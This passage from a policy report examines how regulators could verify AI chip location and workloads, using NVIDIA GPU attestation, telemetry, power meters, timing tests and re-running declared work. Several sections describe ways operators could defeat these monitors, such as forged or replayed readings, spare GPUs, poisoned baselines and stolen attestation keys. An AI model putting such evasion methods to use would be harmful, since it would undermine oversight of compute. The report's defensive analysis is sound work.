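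Compute zones are also weak evidence of location. Each zone represents a physical or cloud location, but NVIDIA's *Inventory* explains that the operator supplies the zone's name when enrolling the agent. An operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Kuala Lumpur", so the zones don't establish that the software can detect where hardware is, which Tom's Hardware inferred from them.

Delay can provide stronger evidence, but only if the GPU signs the reply that NVIDIA times. Suppose a smuggler moves a server from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer behind to answer NVIDIA's messages. If NVIDIA times only the agent's replies, that computer can answer immediately and forward the readings from Shenzhen later. If the reply must contain a fresh nonce signed by the GPU, the computer has to wait for the signature from Shenzhen, which adds at least 17 milliseconds.

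Neither Tom's Hardware nor TRT World specifies which of these NVIDIA times. With the mode off, a Blackwell GPU could support the stronger version, but a Hopper GPU couldn't with NVIDIA's current tools because it has no way to sign the reply. For a Hopper server, network delay can at best locate the computer running the agent, and the regulator would have to trust the operator about which GPUs are attached to it.

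NVIDIA also doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

### Why the tools don't attest Hopper

NVIDIA told Reuters that the location feature would appear first on Blackwell and that it was exploring options for Hopper and the older Ampere generation. Five months later, it released Fleet Intelligence, which supported monitoring on Hopper but attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Version 1.4 added monitoring for Ampere and Ada Lovelace. In the release notes up to version 1.6, NVIDIA hasn't announced attestation for Hopper, Ampere or Ada Lovelace. Owners of these older GPUs have so far gained monitoring, but no signed evidence with the mode off.

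There are three possible explanations for the Hopper gap, and they have different consequences for regulators.

Hopper clearly has most of the hardware it needs for attestation, including support for SPDM, the protocol Corelib uses. When a user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked which GPUs supported SPDM and attestation, in the thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, the reply called Ampere's version a proof of concept and said that "right now it's effectively just Hopper". Hopper could still have a subtler hardware limit. For example, it might not protect the reporting process well enough from the host when the mode is off.

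**Firmware.** The H100 might start its reporting code only when it enters the mode. This would fit the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, in which the same processor appears to switch on the mode and write the attestation report. Corelib would have nothing to communicate with when the mode was off. To change this, NVIDIA would have to write new firmware, and operators would have to install it on every Hopper server. Reuters' source at NVIDIA said Blackwell has stronger attestation features than earlier generations, which would fit either a firmware or a hardware limit.

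**Product support.** NVIDIA may simply not have adapted and tested its tools for Hopper. Even Blackwell owners had to wait for a later release of its SDK to get attestation outside the mode. NVIDIA's documents are also unclear about what Hopper can do. For attestation outside the mode, the SDK's instructions list NVML as an alternative to Corelib and require only "a supported NVIDIA GPU", but the introduction to `nvattest` associates NVML with the mode.

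An operator could test this by turning the mode off on an H100 and trying to collect an attestation report through NVML. A valid report would show that the gap is in product support, which NVIDIA could close by updating its tools. An error would leave the firmware and hardware explanations open. On present evidence, a firmware or support limit seems more likely than a permanent hardware one, but a regulator shouldn't count on NVIDIA to fix it.

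As a workaround that doesn't depend on NVIDIA, an operator could turn the mode on only for the check. The operator would let current jobs finish, switch the GPU into the mode, start a small CVM, collect the report and switch back. If this took an hour a month, each GPU would be unavailable for about 0.14% of the year (12/8,760), far less than the loss from training permanently in the mode.

The server would still need a CPU that can run a CVM, and the operator would have to prepare the host in advance. The monthly report would describe only the firmware that was running during that hour. But the check would be more useful for confirming a GPU's identity, because the fused key stays with the chip. It could show an export regulator that a buyer still had access to the H100s it had declared, even if the GPUs spent the rest of the month with the mode off.

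### An example with 10,000 GPUs

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a country has 6,000 Hopper and 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, and operators run 5% of each generation in confidential-computing mode. Suppose also that every operator cooperates with the regulator but changes no settings.

| Group | GPUs | Device evidence | Attested workload evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mode off | 5,700 | No supported method | None |
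| Hopper, mode on | 300 | Yes, through a CVM | Possible |
| Blackwell, mode off | 3,800 | Yes, through Corelib | None |
| Blackwell, mode on | 200 | Yes, through a CVM | Possible |
| Total covered | 10,000 | 4,300 | At most 500 |

The regulator could get device evidence from 43% of the fleet, although only 5% has the mode on. Fleet Intelligence could collect 3,800 of the 4,300 reports automatically. The other 500 would have to come from inside CVMs, many of which might belong to cloud customers. The regulator could see the remaining 5,700 Hopper GPUs only as inventory entries reported by their operators.

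The number of GPUs with attested workload evidence might be well below 500, because turning the mode on is only one of the requirements.

The same calculation works for other fleets. If there are *H* Hopper and *B* Blackwell GPUs, and operators run shares *h* and *b* of them in the mode, then:

- device evidence can cover *B* + *hH* GPUs
- attested workload evidence can cover at most *bB* + *hH* GPUs.

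The first formula doesn't include *b*, the share of Blackwell GPUs with the mode on. Persuading more Blackwell owners to turn the mode on would therefore give the regulator no more device evidence, though it could provide more workload evidence.

Replacing old GPUs would extend device evidence to more GPUs, but not workload evidence. If operators replaced 1,000 of the Hopper GPUs with Blackwell ones and still ran 5% of each generation in the mode, device evidence could cover 5,250 GPUs, up from 4,300, while workload evidence could still cover at most 500. If NVIDIA made attestation available on Hopper with the mode off, device evidence could cover all 10,000 GPUs, but the limit for workload evidence would still be 500.

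## What evidence is there about workloads when the mode is off?

With confidential-computing mode off, a GPU's signed report covers its identity and firmware but not what it is computing, so evidence about workloads has to come from elsewhere. The two most promising sources are power meters that the operator doesn't control, which can reveal undeclared training, and re-running a sample of declared work, which can confirm that a particular model produced particular outputs. Both could work on GPUs already deployed, including Hopper GPUs that have no supported way to sign a report with the mode off. However, researchers have tested the meters only on single GPUs or in simulation, and re-running work normally requires showing the verifier the model and some of its users' data.

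### Usage data reported by the host

The easiest evidence to get is the data that servers already collect about their GPUs, such as power use and temperature. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether this data could reveal training. Once a second, they recorded nine readings from NVIDIA's management library, including utilization, memory use, power, temperature and PCIe traffic. Training should stand out because each step also computes how to change the model's weights, so it takes about three times as much computation per token as inference.

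Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including the H100, H200 and B200, a classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3.1% of the other work as training. At that rate, a regulator who checked a GPU every 30 seconds would get about 88 false flags a day if the GPU ran only permitted work, so the regulator would have to combine many readings before acting.

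Rahman and Tajdari also tried 20 families of tricks for hiding training. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran across several GPUs. It did worse on single GPUs when the evader had a copy of an earlier classifier and could, for example, train only when that copy didn't flag the workload. Such tricks evaded the earlier classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught 43% to 87% of training disguised by tricks it hadn't been retrained on.

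These tests depend on the readings being real. Since the GPU doesn't sign them, an operator who controls the host could invent them or replay earlier readings from a permitted job, and a better classifier wouldn't help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that a regulator would need protected counters, signed readings and attested monitoring software.

Usage data is more useful when someone other than the suspected party collects it. A cloud provider could use it to check a customer who controls only the software inside a virtual machine. But a customer who rents a whole server and runs its operating system could falsify the readings, just as an owner could.

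Network logs from the host have the same weakness. A separate device that taps the cables would be harder to fool, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) still counts network taps among the methods that require some trust in the operator's hardware or staff.

### Timing puzzles and memory tests

A verifier that can't trust the GPU's readings could give the GPU a task and time the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues propose four such tests in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026). They assume the operator may have modified the host and the GPU's firmware, but can't solve the tasks quickly enough on other kinds of hardware.

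| Test | What the GPU has to do | What slows the answer | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Guess inputs until one gives a hash below a target | Other work using the GPU's processors and memory | T4 |
| Delay function | Do a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result | Other work on the general-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | Other work on the tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic | H100 |
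| Memory residency | Hash a large block of data stored in GPU memory | Moving the block out to make room for a model | H100 |

The first three work similarly. The verifier sends fresh puzzles at regular intervals, checks the answers and averages the solving times. If the GPU should solve at least *λ* puzzles per second, the verifier accepts an average time of at most 1/*λ* seconds. When *λ* is 0.5, for example, the limit is two seconds. A longer average suggests that other work is competing for the GPU.

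Proof of work needs many rounds because the time to solve each puzzle depends on luck. If each guess has probability *p* of success, the GPU needs 1/*p* guesses on average, but the standard deviation of the solving time is about as large as the average. After 100 rounds, the measured average would still be uncertain by about 10%. Reliably detecting a hidden job that slowed the puzzles by 5% would take more than a thousand rounds. The delay function's times vary much less.

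The memory test works differently.

1. The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data that the operator can't compress. In the H100 experiment, this block was 60 gigabytes.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, the verifier sends fresh nonces.
3. The GPU computes hashes that require it to read unpredictable parts of the block.
4. The verifier checks the answer and how long it took.

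If the operator has moved the block into the server's ordinary memory, the GPU has to fetch the data over PCIe. The extra delay is roughly the amount of data divided by the speed of that link. In 550 measurements on an H100, the extra delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell whether the block had been moved.

Monfared and colleagues then ran language models alongside the tests. Larger models generally slowed the puzzles more. In the memory test, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model pushed part of the block out of GPU memory, which visibly delayed the answer. The three puzzles reduced a running model's output and used more power, while the memory test barely slowed the model and used almost no extra power.

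The experiments are evidence that the tests can detect a busy GPU, but not that they can identify what it is running. The competing jobs were all inference, so the experiments don't show whether the tests can distinguish inference from training. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds, give no false-alarm or missed-detection rates, and call the measurements "heuristic indicators" rather than proof.

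An uncooperative operator could also evade the tests in simple ways. If puzzles arrived only occasionally, it could pause a hidden job to answer each one. It could also answer with a spare GPU, because the proposed fingerprint, based on rounding errors, identifies the GPU model but not the individual chip. Blackwell's signed reports wouldn't fix this, since the GPU doesn't sign the puzzle's answer.

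The memory test would restrict honest operators too. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, a 60-gigabyte block leaves only 20 for permitted work. The test therefore seems best suited to GPUs that an operator claims are idle, or that a rule limits to small models.

### Power meters the operator doesn't control

A verifier could instead use its own equipment to measure a GPU's electricity use. The operator could still change the workload to disguise it, but couldn't simply report false numbers.

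Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads in five-second traces at about 10 million measurements per second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. Training was recognizable mainly by the brief drop in power use when the GPU updates the model's weights.

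In further tests, four ways of disguising training as inference cut training speed by 28% to 69%. Each disguise was tested against a classifier trained on the other three, which caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. In the fourth, which mixed small LoRA updates with a lot of inference, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

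A classifier like this has to recognize training it has never seen, on someone else's GPU. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids this problem by checking whether the GPU is doing anything other than its declared work. The verifier records the supply current of the operator's GPU while the GPU is idle or doing permitted inference, then looks for later readings that don't match those recordings.

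On an H200, this check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy server could be much higher.

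Kimpson applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to the new recordings. One missed all the training in the hardest case, where training and inference shared the GPU. The other detected it but also flagged all the declared prompt processing as training.

Checking against declared work can fail if the original recording includes training. Kimpson found that adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of the hardest case to zero, and the monitor gave no sign of a problem. An inspector would have to make sure that nobody trains a model during the recording, and test the monitor later with disguised training. An alarm would show only that the work was undeclared. The cause might be training, a scientific calculation or a mistake in the declaration.

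Both experiments used one GPU, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Putting a probe on every GPU in a large data center would take a lot of work, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied a single meter on the building's power supply. In large training runs, the GPUs compute together and then exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. The whole building's power use therefore rises and falls in a rhythm that inference doesn't normally produce.

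In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The strongest disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method detected at least 87% of these disguised runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of days. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

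These results make facility meters look promising, mainly because a verifier could add them without touching the servers. But none of the readings came from a real data center. Other jobs with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms, and training methods that don't keep the GPUs synchronized might avoid detection.

A verifier could also use power readings to calculate an upper limit on undeclared computation of any type. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives such a limit from a power trace. According to Kimpson, the limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work.

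### Re-running a sample of declared work

As in the audit scheme that Gloria Z describes, the operator commits to a record of its work and the verifier checks a random sample. Here the record includes inputs, outputs and settings, and the verifier repeats the computation on a machine it trusts. The original GPU doesn't need to sign anything.

The main difficulty is that the same model can give slightly different results each time it runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the total. The order can depend on the GPU, the software and how many requests the server handles together. These small differences can change which token the model outputs next.

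Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, reduce this variation by having the operator and verifier use the same random seed when choosing tokens. For each possible token *i*, the verifier calculates

*z<sub>i</sub>* = *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* + *T* × *g<sub>i</sub>*

where *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's score for the token, *T* controls how random the output is, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is random noise fixed by the seed. The verifier would choose the token with the highest *z*. If the operator's record contains a different token, the gap between the two *z* values measures how suspicious it is.

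More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, and most mismatches involved small gaps. Within 300 tokens, the method scored a run of the declared model compressed to 4-bit numbers as more suspicious than an honest one more than 99.9% of the time (AUC above 0.999). Smaller changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from different kinds of GPU.

Exact matches may be possible with better records. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated inference runs matched bit for bit if the GPU model, the weights, the software, the way the model was split across GPUs, and the number of requests processed together all stayed the same. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the rounding of A100, L40, L40S and H100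 GPUs on a CPU, so a verifier might not need the same GPUs as the operator.

With exact matching, the chance of catching a false record depends on the number of samples. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

For *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 3,200, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 96%. Cankaya's estimates imply that checking this many typical requests a day, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would take at least 30 server CPUs. Sampling is much worse at finding rarer violations. If only one record in a million were false, the same check would have about a 0.3% chance of finding one.

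Training is harder to check. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that two honest runs that start from different random weights produce different but equally valid models, so the verifier needs the original starting point or copies saved during the run. Cankaya tested only inference and notes that common training software can add numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can make training repeatable, but *OVIG* (2026) warns that this can raise costs and change the training process.

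Some proposals accept approximate matches instead. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a training protocol for older GPUs that lack their own confidential-computing mode. A protected area on the CPU secretly chooses a few training steps, repeats some or all of the calculation, and stops the run if the GPU's result is too far off. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) records data at the boundaries between blocks of a model so that a customer can recompute one block in a protected environment. An operator could still make changes small enough to fall within the permitted error, and recomputing steps on a CPU is slow.

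Re-running declared work can't reveal work the operator left out of its records, even if the results match perfectly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes combining re-running with an account of all the computing available. Suppose 1,000 GPUs provide 24,000 GPU-hours in a day, and the verifier confirms declared work that needs 18,000. If power readings show that the GPUs were idle for another 5,000, only 1,000 GPU-hours remain unexplained. The verifier would have to measure how long the declared work takes, because an operator could exaggerate the time.

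### Inspection

Inspectors can look for things that remote methods miss, such as undeclared servers or a cable that bypasses a meter. They can also examine code, job records and saved models, and question staff. But the operator produces most of the records and could run different software after the inspectors leave.

Inspectors could also miss a training run because of when they visit. If they came on one random day every 90 days, a secret 30-day run would have about a one-in-three chance of being in progress when they arrived. They might still find traces of a finished run, but the operator would have had time to delete them.

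Inspection is probably most valuable in support of other methods, because someone has to install the power meters, seal them against tampering, watch the operator record its permitted workloads and investigate alarms. Kimpson compares these alarms to anomalies in nuclear safeguards, which lead to further checks but don't by themselves prove a violation.

### Comparison with attested workload evidence

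The table compares these methods with attestation from a GPU in confidential-computing mode and a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

| Evidence | Strength against an uncooperative operator | Private data exposed | Readiness on deployed GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested workload, mode on | Strong for the measured program, if the hardware resists attack; doesn't cover other machines | Little | Available on supported servers, but not for one job across a large cluster |
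| Host-reported usage data | Weak, because the operator can forge it | Usage patterns | Available now |
| Timing and memory tests | Uncertain; no error rates, and a spare GPU could answer | Little | Research software |
| Power meter on each GPU | Strong in small tests, if the meter and original recording are secure | Detailed power readings | Needs equipment at every GPU |
| Power meter on the building | Strong in simulation against large training runs | Coarse power readings | Easy to add, but untested at a real site |
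| Re-running declared work | Strong for declared inference; none for undeclared work | Model weights and sampled user data | Working research software for inference; less developed for training |
| Inspection | Depends on access, notice and frequency | Potentially everything on site | Available now |

Power meters can reveal private information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals from hardware to recover a model's structure and even its weights. A building meter that takes a few readings per second should reveal much less than a probe that takes millions. If workloads are re-run, a few machines with confidential-computing mode on could protect the data, as in Gloria Z's scheme.

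If no GPUs have confidential-computing mode enabled, a regulator could still reasonably hope to support three kinds of claim. Power meters could show that a data center used for inference probably isn't running a large training job. Power meters or memory tests could show that GPUs declared idle aren't doing heavy work. If the operator is willing to reveal a declared model and a sample of its declared outputs, rerunning the model could show that it produced them.

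The regulator couldn't use these methods to verify that every private conversation passed through a required safety filter while keeping the conversations secret. It also couldn't tell from power readings which data an operator used for training, or whether a training run was producing a permitted model or a prohibited one of similar size. Evidence on these points would have to come from attested software, or from an operator that opened its code, data and records to inspectors.

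## What stays unproved when the mode is on?

If every operator turned on confidential-computing mode and left it on, a verifier could get far more workload evidence than it can now. It still wouldn't know whether undeclared GPUs existed or whether the programs in the protected machines followed the rules. It would also have to trust NVIDIA's keys and reference measurements, and trust that the operator hadn't tampered with the hardware. A verifier can reduce each of these doubts, but mostly with other tools.

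### GPUs that never answer

An attestation report covers only the GPU that signs it, so valid reports give a verifier no information about GPUs that didn't reply. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, may be an example of how many GPUs can go unaccounted for. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA catalogued servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. There may be an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the other 50,000 may have gone to China. But even if all 86,000 had been in confidential-computing mode and passed attestation, a verifier would have learned nothing about the rest.

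Epoch AI estimates that, across all routes, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The operators of those chips are unlikely to volunteer them for attestation.

If the verifier has its own list of chips, it can at least see which ones are not reporting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census based on chip makers' records and any government registries. It suggests a low threshold for registration, since keeping the list would be cheap and would make it easier to add other checks later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds checks on the location and owner of a random sample of chips.

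An inspector could detect missing chips with a small random sample if many were missing. Suppose a registry listed 136,000 GPUs and 50,000 had disappeared. If the inspector asked to see ten at random, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one was missing. If only 1% of the GPUs were missing, the inspector would need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. The inspector would have to see each chip or time its reply, because a smuggled GPU could send a signed reply from abroad.

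The list would be harder to compile for chips that companies have already sold and resold. A verifier would probably need satellite images, suppliers' records or whistleblowers to find whole undeclared data centers.

A registry also doesn't show what a declared GPU does between reports, or what runs in a second, unmonitored confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the same server. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines a possible solution in which chips sign a certificate for every workload. Secure boot would have to be permanent so that the operator couldn't skip or delete a certificate. This would go well beyond what the mode does today, and developers would still need a way to identify models and data that an operator had deliberately disguised.

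### What "driver" means in a GPU report

When a GPU does respond, the verified result includes a driver version and a comparison with NVIDIA's reference file for that driver. This still doesn't prove that the server is running NVIDIA's genuine driver.

GPU attestation doesn't measure NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part that runs inside the server's operating system. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum discovered this by accident when attestation still passed after they had modified and loaded the driver, as described in the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* According to the reply, the driver package includes firmware, which the driver loads onto the GPU. The GPU measures this firmware, along with the VBIOS and the settings in its fuses.

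CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of H100s on Google Cloud, reaches the same conclusion. The gap matters because the driver sets up the encrypted session with the GPU and holds its keys. A malicious driver could leak those keys or interfere with the encryption while the GPU kept producing valid reports.

The CPU's report can cover the driver if someone sets up the virtual machine to measure it. CENSUS suggests two Linux tools for this. The Integrity Measurement Architecture records hashes of files as the system uses them, and dm-verity checks data read from a disk against a hash fixed in advance.

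The verifier also has to link the two reports. Intel's combined check wasn't working on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked them by hand.

1. The client sends a nonce to a small server program inside the CVM.
2. The program creates a new key pair and certificate. It then gets a CPU report that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks the CPU report, including the measurements of the virtual machine.
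4. The client opens an encrypted connection to the program and confirms that the certificate is the same one.
5. The program checks that the mode is on, that the GPU isn't in the developer setting and that it is ready for work. It then attests the GPU, using a second nonce that it generates itself, and returns the result.
6. If the client accepts the result, it uploads its work over the same connection.

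The client never communicates with the GPU directly. It relies on the program to query the right GPU and report its response accurately, so the measurements in step 3 must cover that program, and someone must have reviewed it.

### A measured program can still break the rules

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether it follows a rule. An auditor has to read the code, and the measurement has to include everything that could change what the code does. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. For example, if the measurement left out a launch setting that could turn off a safety filter, an operator could run the approved program without the filter and still pass the check.

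Measuring the model can go wrong too. Two models that behave differently might have the same hash if the method doesn't fix the order of the weights or takes the hash too early in loading. The auditor also needs to know that the program on the server came from the code it reviewed. Ideally, anyone could check this by rebuilding the program from source and getting an identical copy, but this isn't yet normal practice, and AI companies keep much of their code secret.

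These are mostly familiar software problems, and Gloria Z considers most of them hard but solvable. A company could remove unneeded parts of the operating system, include every relevant setting in the measurement, and withhold the model's decryption key until attestation succeeds. A regulator would still need access to the code and enough staff to review each update.

A government that required the mode but didn't specify an approved program might be worse off than before. Without the mode, a cloud provider willing to help an inspector can examine a customer's GPU memory from the host, but the mode prevents this, and the customer may refuse to help. On Blackwell, the mode also encrypts traffic between GPUs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a network tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or someone shares the key. Power meters would still work, but they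 reveal much less.

Any rule that requires the mode should therefore also require an approved, measured program. Otherwise, an operator could comply with the rule and use the mode to hide a prohibited training run.

### When the customer and the operator are on the same side

Confidential computing protects a customer from the operator of the host machine. A regulator may have to treat the customer and the operator as one uncooperative party that owns the building and can open the servers.

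| Situation | Who might cheat | How well the mode fits |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital rents GPUs from a cloud provider | The provider | This is the intended use |
| A regulator checks an AI company that rents from an independent provider | The AI company | Well, if the regulator has approved the program and the provider guards the hardware |
| A regulator checks an AI company that owns its data center | Tenant and host together | Good protection against software tampering, but somebody else has to guard the hardware |
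| A treaty body checks a rival state | Tenant, host, guards and perhaps suppliers | Poorly, unless other methods support it |

The mode's defences against the host are fairly broad. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which an attacker may control the host's operating system, alter traffic between the CPU and GPU, replace the VBIOS and even unplug the GPU. Their model excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip package. It also excludes attempts to cut off service, so an operator can always stop the reports by shutting down a machine.

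*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the weaker physical protection to a commercial trade-off in which hardware vendors, working with cloud operators, have increasingly accepted less resistance to physical attack in return for very low overhead. This makes sense for most customers, because a cloud provider has its own reasons to lock its server rooms and watch its staff, but it makes less sense when the party under investigation controls access to the server room.

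Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on the CPU side of such systems. Vendors generally don't design these products to stop sophisticated physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting the properties of AI models using Intel TDX and an H100, also puts physical attacks out of scope.

Workload evidence is especially vulnerable to a failure on the CPU side. Gloria Z notes that anyone with a chip's secret key could, in principle, sign a valid report containing any measurements. An operator that obtained a CPU's key could therefore claim to be running an approved program while running something else. The GPU's key is separate, so the verifier might still have reliable evidence of the GPU's identity and firmware. But it would lose the workload evidence, which was the main reason to require the mode.

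In the worst case, the operator has modified both the host and the GPU's firmware. Monfared and colleagues conclude that ordinary remote attestation fails in that situation. To run modified firmware on an NVIDIA GPU, an operator would first have to defeat the chip's signature checks.

The industry's security record gives some reason for caution. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Vendors can fix many such flaws with updates, but usually not those in the hardware itself. If such a flaw required replacing the chips, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Gu and colleagues also found, and reported to NVIDIA, that some control information passes unencrypted between the driver and the H100, which could let a hostile host repeat,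 reorder or drop some commands.

A regulator could compensate by guarding the hardware with tamper-evident seals, cameras and unannounced visits. These would make physical attacks riskier, as would employees who might report them. This might be enough for a domestic regulator, because a company caught opening sealed servers would face penalties. A state has more resources than a company and less to fear from inspectors, and Gloria Z expects some physical attacks to be relatively easy in a treaty setting.

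For a treaty, it may be more practical to guard only the few machines that re-run samples of declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a version in which the verifier would supply and guard these machines, and the inspected party would control what information left the room.

### How much depends on NVIDIA

Even if a GPU is perfectly guarded, a verifier still has to trust NVIDIA's signatures. NVIDIA certifies each chip's key, signs its firmware, publishes the reference measurements and decides which certificates to revoke. If NVIDIA certified a key that wasn't in a real GPU, whoever held the key could fake a GPU that passed every check. If it signed firmware with a hidden function and added the hash to its reference files, that firmware would pass too. NVIDIA could also make a genuine GPU fail by revoking its certificate. None of the evaluations discussed here found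 NVIDIA doing any of this, but a rival government would have to consider the possibility.

Intel, which makes the CPU, has similar power. CENSUS found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a CPU's attestation key, so it could re-sign an altered CPU report and the certificates would still look valid. CENSUS calls this unlikely, since Intel would have to act maliciously, but advises customers to check the measurements themselves. A customer who just accepts the verdict of Intel's attestation service is trusting that service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found a bug, apparently unintentional, that showed how this could go wrong, and reported it to Intel.

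The evaluation was otherwise fairly reassuring. The core attestation steps worked as expected, and CENSUS rebuilt the Intel component that signs CPU reports and got a matching hash. It couldn't do the same for the Intel module that isolates the virtual machines, because Intel offered no way to reproduce it in April 2025. Google's tool could reproduce the measurement of the virtual machine's startup firmware, but Google hadn't published the source code.

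**Local verification.** Even a verifier that compares measurements on its own machine needs reference files and certificate status from NVIDIA. For sites with no outside connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers Trust Outpost, which stores copies of both on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

Local verification would keep NVIDIA from seeing or changing the result of a particular check, and it could continue during a dispute or an internet outage. But NVIDIA would still supply the known-good values, and a government that relied on Trust Outpost would need the company's continued cooperation, which US policy might affect.

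**Independent review.** Outside experts could look for hidden functions in the firmware, but NVIDIA keeps most of the relevant code closed, apart from its kernel driver and some attestation tools. NVIDIA could let a government's experts examine the source code in a secure room, but they would also need to confirm that it matched the firmware on the chips.

Hardware is harder to review. Checking a scan of a chip against its design files is an open research problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Gloria Z sees promise in open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. These could make future GPUs easier to trust, but they wouldn't reveal what is inside an H100.

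### What a foreign government could check for itself

A foreign government could still learn a fair amount without relying on NVIDIA's claims, especially if its inspectors had seen the GPUs in person.

| Question | Could the government check it? |
|---|---|
| Is the report new and unaltered? | Yes, with its own nonce and verification software |
| Is this a GPU that inspectors have already seen? | Largely. Inspectors could record its device certificate on site and look for the same one later, but they couldn't rule out a copied key |
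| Has the firmware changed since the last check? | Largely, by keeping its own record of the measurements. It would have to trust the GPU to measure itself correctly |
| Does the firmware have a hidden function? | Only with the source code and a way to match it to the firmware on the chip |
| Has NVIDIA certified keys for GPUs that don't exist? | Not from the certificates, though a register made in person would exclude such GPUs |
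| Has NVIDIA revoked every stolen key? | No |

A US regulator would be in a stronger position, because it could question NVIDIA's staff, inspect its records and penalize it for lying. Gloria Z thinks relying only on hardware vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable for a treaty between rivals. Separate power meters and network taps wouldn't depend on NVIDIA's keys, and both sides could examine the devices' designs and take random samples apart. But precise monitoring might require one device per GPU, so the parties could have to manufacture and install millions.

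## Could the mode be made a condition of purchase?

NVIDIA could probably require companies that want to keep buying its GPUs to enable confidential-computing mode, but there is no sign that it has. The closest it has come is a requirement, announced in November 2026, that neoclouds outside the United States use a monitoring tool that works with the mode off. A contract would have limited force over second-hand GPUs and almost none over smuggled ones. Model developers can apply a different kind of pressure by withholding the keys to their models from any server that fails attestation.

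### The requirement for foreign neoclouds

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programs. One measure requires non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, which lets them "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to the press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. Congress was about to question NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how the company's advanced chips had ended up in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

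Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Fleet Intelligence already monitored more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. For comparison, Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. The 100,000 figure gives an idea of how widely operators have installed the tool, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure how well the tool works against diversion.

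NVIDIA also said it would continue visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that products were still in permitted locations. An inspector might find an empty rack whose GPUs still appear in the inventory.

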